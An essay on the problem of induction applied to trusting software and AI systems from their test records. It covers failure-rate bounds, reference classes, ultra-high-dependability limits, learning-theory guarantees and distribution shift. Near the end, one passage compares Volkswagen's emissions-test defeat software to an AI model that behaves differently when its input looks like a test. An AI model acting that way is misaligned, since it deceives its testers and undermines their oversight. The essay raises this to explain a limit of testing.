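To show that induction has a special defect, someone would have to find a feature that induction lacks and that people can recognise in deduction without argument. The best candidate is that almost everyone who understands A and B can see that Z must be true. The gambler may say she sees just as directly that twenty heads make another head more likely, but many gamblers who have watched the same tosses are equally sure that a tail is due.

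## Predicting a system's behaviour from its record

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell describes a chicken that expects its daily feed until the farmer wrings its neck. He remarks that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". The chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it, because its record of meals had no exceptions and more evidence of the same type would not have helped.

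People who trust a machine because it has always worked are in a similar position. Few of them doubt induction in general, but they still need to know how much a good record supports and what they must assume to rely on it.

### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a hospital wants to use a program that calculates drug doses. Engineers test it on 1,000 cases, and it gets every dose right. If the program has the same probability *p* of failing on each case, and the cases are independent, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. A program that fails on 0.1 per cent of cases would pass about 37 per cent of the time, so the tests don't rule out that failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, the probability of passing falls to about 5 per cent, and at 1 per cent it is less than one in 20,000. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore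 about 0.3 per cent.

As with Williams's samples, the probability that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent depends on the prior, so it need not be 95 per cent. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 such programs fail on 0.5 per cent of cases, and the other one never fails. A faulty program has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the tests, but faulty programs are so common that a program that passes is still about 87 per cent likely to be faulty.

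The limit also depends on how the engineers chose the cases. If they ran the same case 1,000 times, and the program always gives the same output for the same input, they carried out only one test. If they used 20 groups of 50 almost identical patients, they carried out closer to 20 tests, for which the upper limit is about 14 per cent. They also have to be able to recognise a wrong dose.

The assumption that *p* stays the same is harder to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that software does not wear out as hardware does. A program either meets its specification or does not, and its failures look random only because the outside world supplies its inputs unpredictably. The failure rate therefore depends on the patients as well as the program. If the hospital starts admitting different patients,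 *p* can change even if nobody changes the program.

The hypothesis that the dose program never fails and the hypothesis that it works for 1,000 cases and fails on every case after that both give the test record a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Another 9,000 successful tests would refute the second hypothesis, but not the hypothesis that the program fails from the 10,001st case on. The engineers' calculation excludes all such hypotheses only because it assumes a constant *p*.

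Computers sometimes do fail at the 1,001st case after 1,000 successes, though most people would dismiss such a failure as an invention like "grue". In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power after 248 days of being switched on continuously, even if it had run without trouble until then, because a software counter in its generator control units would overflow.

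### Which past cases count as similar

Suppose the hospital's next patient is a premature baby. The 1,000 test cases included 40 children, none of them premature. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent for patients in general and about 7 per cent for children. The tests set no limit for premature babies. These results are all correct, but they support very different decisions about whether to use the program.

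Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is Ayer's objection to defining probability as frequency, applied to doses instead of coin tosses. Narrowing the class gives the hospital patients who are more like the next one, but the narrowest class contains only the next patient, whom nobody has observed yet.

The problem arises even if the next patient is an ordinary adult. The record covers only the first 1,000 cases, and hers comes later. To apply the record to her, the engineers must assume exchangeability, meaning that a patient's place in the sequence makes no difference. They also assume that premature birth might make a difference. Both assumptions are sensible, but neither comes from the 1,000 cases.

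The chicken could also have based its prediction on a better class, the earlier chickens on the farm. If it had known what happened to them once they were fully grown, it would have been less confident about its next meal. In the chapter *On Induction*, Russell adds that a man who has seen many white swans should be more cautious about generalising to all swans if he also knows that colour varies greatly within many species. That knowledge comes from observing other animals, so the man must already have decided that they are a guide to swans.

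Engineers face the same choice when they trust a new program because the company's earlier programs worked. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically. The two might share an application, a developer and a set of tools, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

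Even if the engineers settle that question, a company has usually finished too few projects to support a strong conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule of succession to a development method that has succeeded every time so far. After ten successes, the probability that the next project will succeed is 11/12, which leaves a 1/12 chance of failure, far too high for the controls of an airliner.

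### How little testing can establish

For the most critical equipment, even very long tests are too short to show that it is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, and they ask whether anyone could show that software meets a similar standard.

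They suppose that a program has a constant but unknown failure rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, its probability of running for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, someone would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

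Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reach a similar result without a prior. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Someone testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be about 114 years.

Engineers could try to shorten the process by removing faults as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli apply this to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing the first six faults from one program cut its failure rate to less than one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, meeting the requirement would take 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The improvement slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a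 study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the earlier record may no longer apply.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams may make the same mistakes, or all find the same inputs difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More reliable programs might fail together too rarely to be observed in a century of testing, but still too often for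 the system to meet its requirement.

These results depend partly on the starting assumptions. The formula *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) comes from treating every failure rate as equally likely, which gives no weight to the possibility that the program has no faults. Suppose the hospital's engineers instead apply Jeffreys's prior for the coin to the dose program, starting with a 50 per cent chance that it is perfect and spreading the other half evenly over failure rates from 0 to 100 per cent. After 1,000 successful tests, they should be 99.9 per cent sure that it is perfect. The tests seem to establish this much only because the engineers gave perfection such a high probability beforehand.

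Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good development practices are evidence that a program is perfect, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. But they found it discouraging that people did not keep records of how often "proved" properties of programs turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to know how confident these practices should make us that a program is perfect.

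Butler and Finelli also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, although engineers then have to worry more about whether the simulation is accurate and whether they can identify wrong answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures show why the type of system matters. If a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 days instead of a million years. Aircraft controls receive about ten inputs a second, so testing them can't be shortened this way.

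A long period of ordinary use can provide evidence that tests can't, but people have to rely on the product to collect it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Expert analysis is not a safe substitute for use. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are unlikely enough are often wrong.

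### Guarantees relative to a model

Engineers can read the instructions in an ordinary program, but a trained model follows rules that a learning algorithm derived from examples. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning algorithms have the same average success if every possible pattern is equally likely, which may seem to imply that none is better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard algorithms need both data and a "model", which here means a set of candidate rules that someone has to supply. We can then ask how well an algorithm does with the candidates it has.

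Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will react badly to a drug. It lists a million candidate rules, and an algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on 10,000 past patients. If past and new patients are independent draws from the same population, the chosen rule's expected error rate on new patients exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *m*/(2*n*)), where *m* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of past patients. In this case the limit is about 2.6 percentage points, and it holds no matter how reactions depend on the patients' characteristics. If the algorithm instead picked the rule with the *most* errors, its expected error rate would be within the same margin of the worst candidate's.

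This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the choice of algorithm is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that any of the candidates is accurate. If the best of them is wrong about 40 per cent of patients, the algorithm can meet its guarantee and still be wrong about more than 42 per cent. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains, the algorithm is justified only relative to a model, and no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. Someone who defends her choice of candidates will appeal to earlier inferences, which need their own assumptions, so she will soon face Hume's problem in its original form.

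Neural networks make it harder even to state what the model is. They are often flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, so we can learn little about the designers' assumptions from the list of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that training tends to find solutions that are simple in some sense, which would help explain why networks often predict new cases well. If so, part of the assumption lies in the training method, and a designer can rely on it without being able to say exactly what it is.

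### When conditions change

The guarantee applies only if new patients come from the same population as past ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that mathematicians can relax this requirement a little, but not much. Suppose the hospital begins to treat patients from another region, who make up 5 per cent of its new cases, and nothing else changes. Even if the rule is wrong about every patient from that region, its overall error rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, so the old record is still useful. But to rely on this limit, the hospital must predict that the figure will be 5 per cent and that its other patients will come from the same population as before.

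*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more pessimistic about AI. It argues that human intelligence and its environment keep changing in ways that no sample can adequately represent, so good results in training and testing never guarantee good performance in use. The paper is right that there is no guarantee, but a system can work well without one. As the hospital example shows, the damage depends on how much conditions change and how badly the system copes with the new cases. Changed conditions are still a real danger. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes them as a well-established reason why models perform worse outside their training environments, and adds that the process that supplies the correct answers for training may change as well.

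*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) tries to do without the assumption of random sampling. It treats the difference between two sets of data as a disturbance and derives limits on the error that a model trained on one set can make on the other. The hospital then doesn't have to assume that its patients come from a fixed population. But to apply such a limit to next year's patients, the hospital must estimate how much they will differ from this year's.

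Tests can also differ from use in a way that makes a system look better than it is. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have lengthened the record without revealing this. An AI model that behaved differently whenever its input looked like a test would pose the same problem, and its testers would need evidence from ordinary use or from inside the model.

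### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

Russell's example of the sunrise shows why it helps to know how something works. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. We can also reason that the earth is a spinning body, and that such bodies keep spinning unless something interferes. This gives us much more evidence, because every observation that supports the laws of motion also supports our prediction. It also tells us what could prevent the sunrise, such as a collision with another large body. Similarly, Russell's chicken, which expected to be fed because it always had been, could have predicted better if it had known why people keep chickens.

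Knowing how a mechanism works also helps engineers decide which untested cases are like the tested ones. If a bridge has carried a 40-tonne lorry safely, an engineer who understands how it bears weight will expect it to carry a 30-tonne lorry in the same position. Engineers cannot make this inference about software, because a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. A program can give correct doses for patients of 30 and 40 kilograms and a fatal one for a patient of 35. Littlewood and Strigini give this discontinuity as a reason it is hard to make software safe by designing it for more stress than it will meet in use.

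Reading the program can make up for some of this. The hypothesis that the dose program fails from the 1,001st case on requires something that counts the cases or changes with time. If the engineers find nothing like that in the program or the system that runs it, they have a reason, which the 1,000 tests could not give them, to reject the hypothesis. They might even prove that the program calculates the right dose for every weight, including those of premature babies.

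Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings. People can make mistakes in proofs, and the description may leave out something that matters, such as a nurse who enters a weight in pounds. Engineers have to judge from experience how often either happens.

Russell says we might doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow because something might interfere with the earth, or because the laws of motion might stop holding. He finds the second doubt more interesting. Our only reason for thinking the laws will hold is that they have held so far, so we are again inferring the future from the past, though with much more evidence. The engineers are in the same position. They have replaced an assumption about the dose program with assumptions about processors and electric currents, for which they have evidence from billions of other machines.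 Anyone who already trusts induction should consider this a great improvement. But the engineers must still expect the processor to carry out its instructions tomorrow as it does today, and their evidence for that comes from the past.
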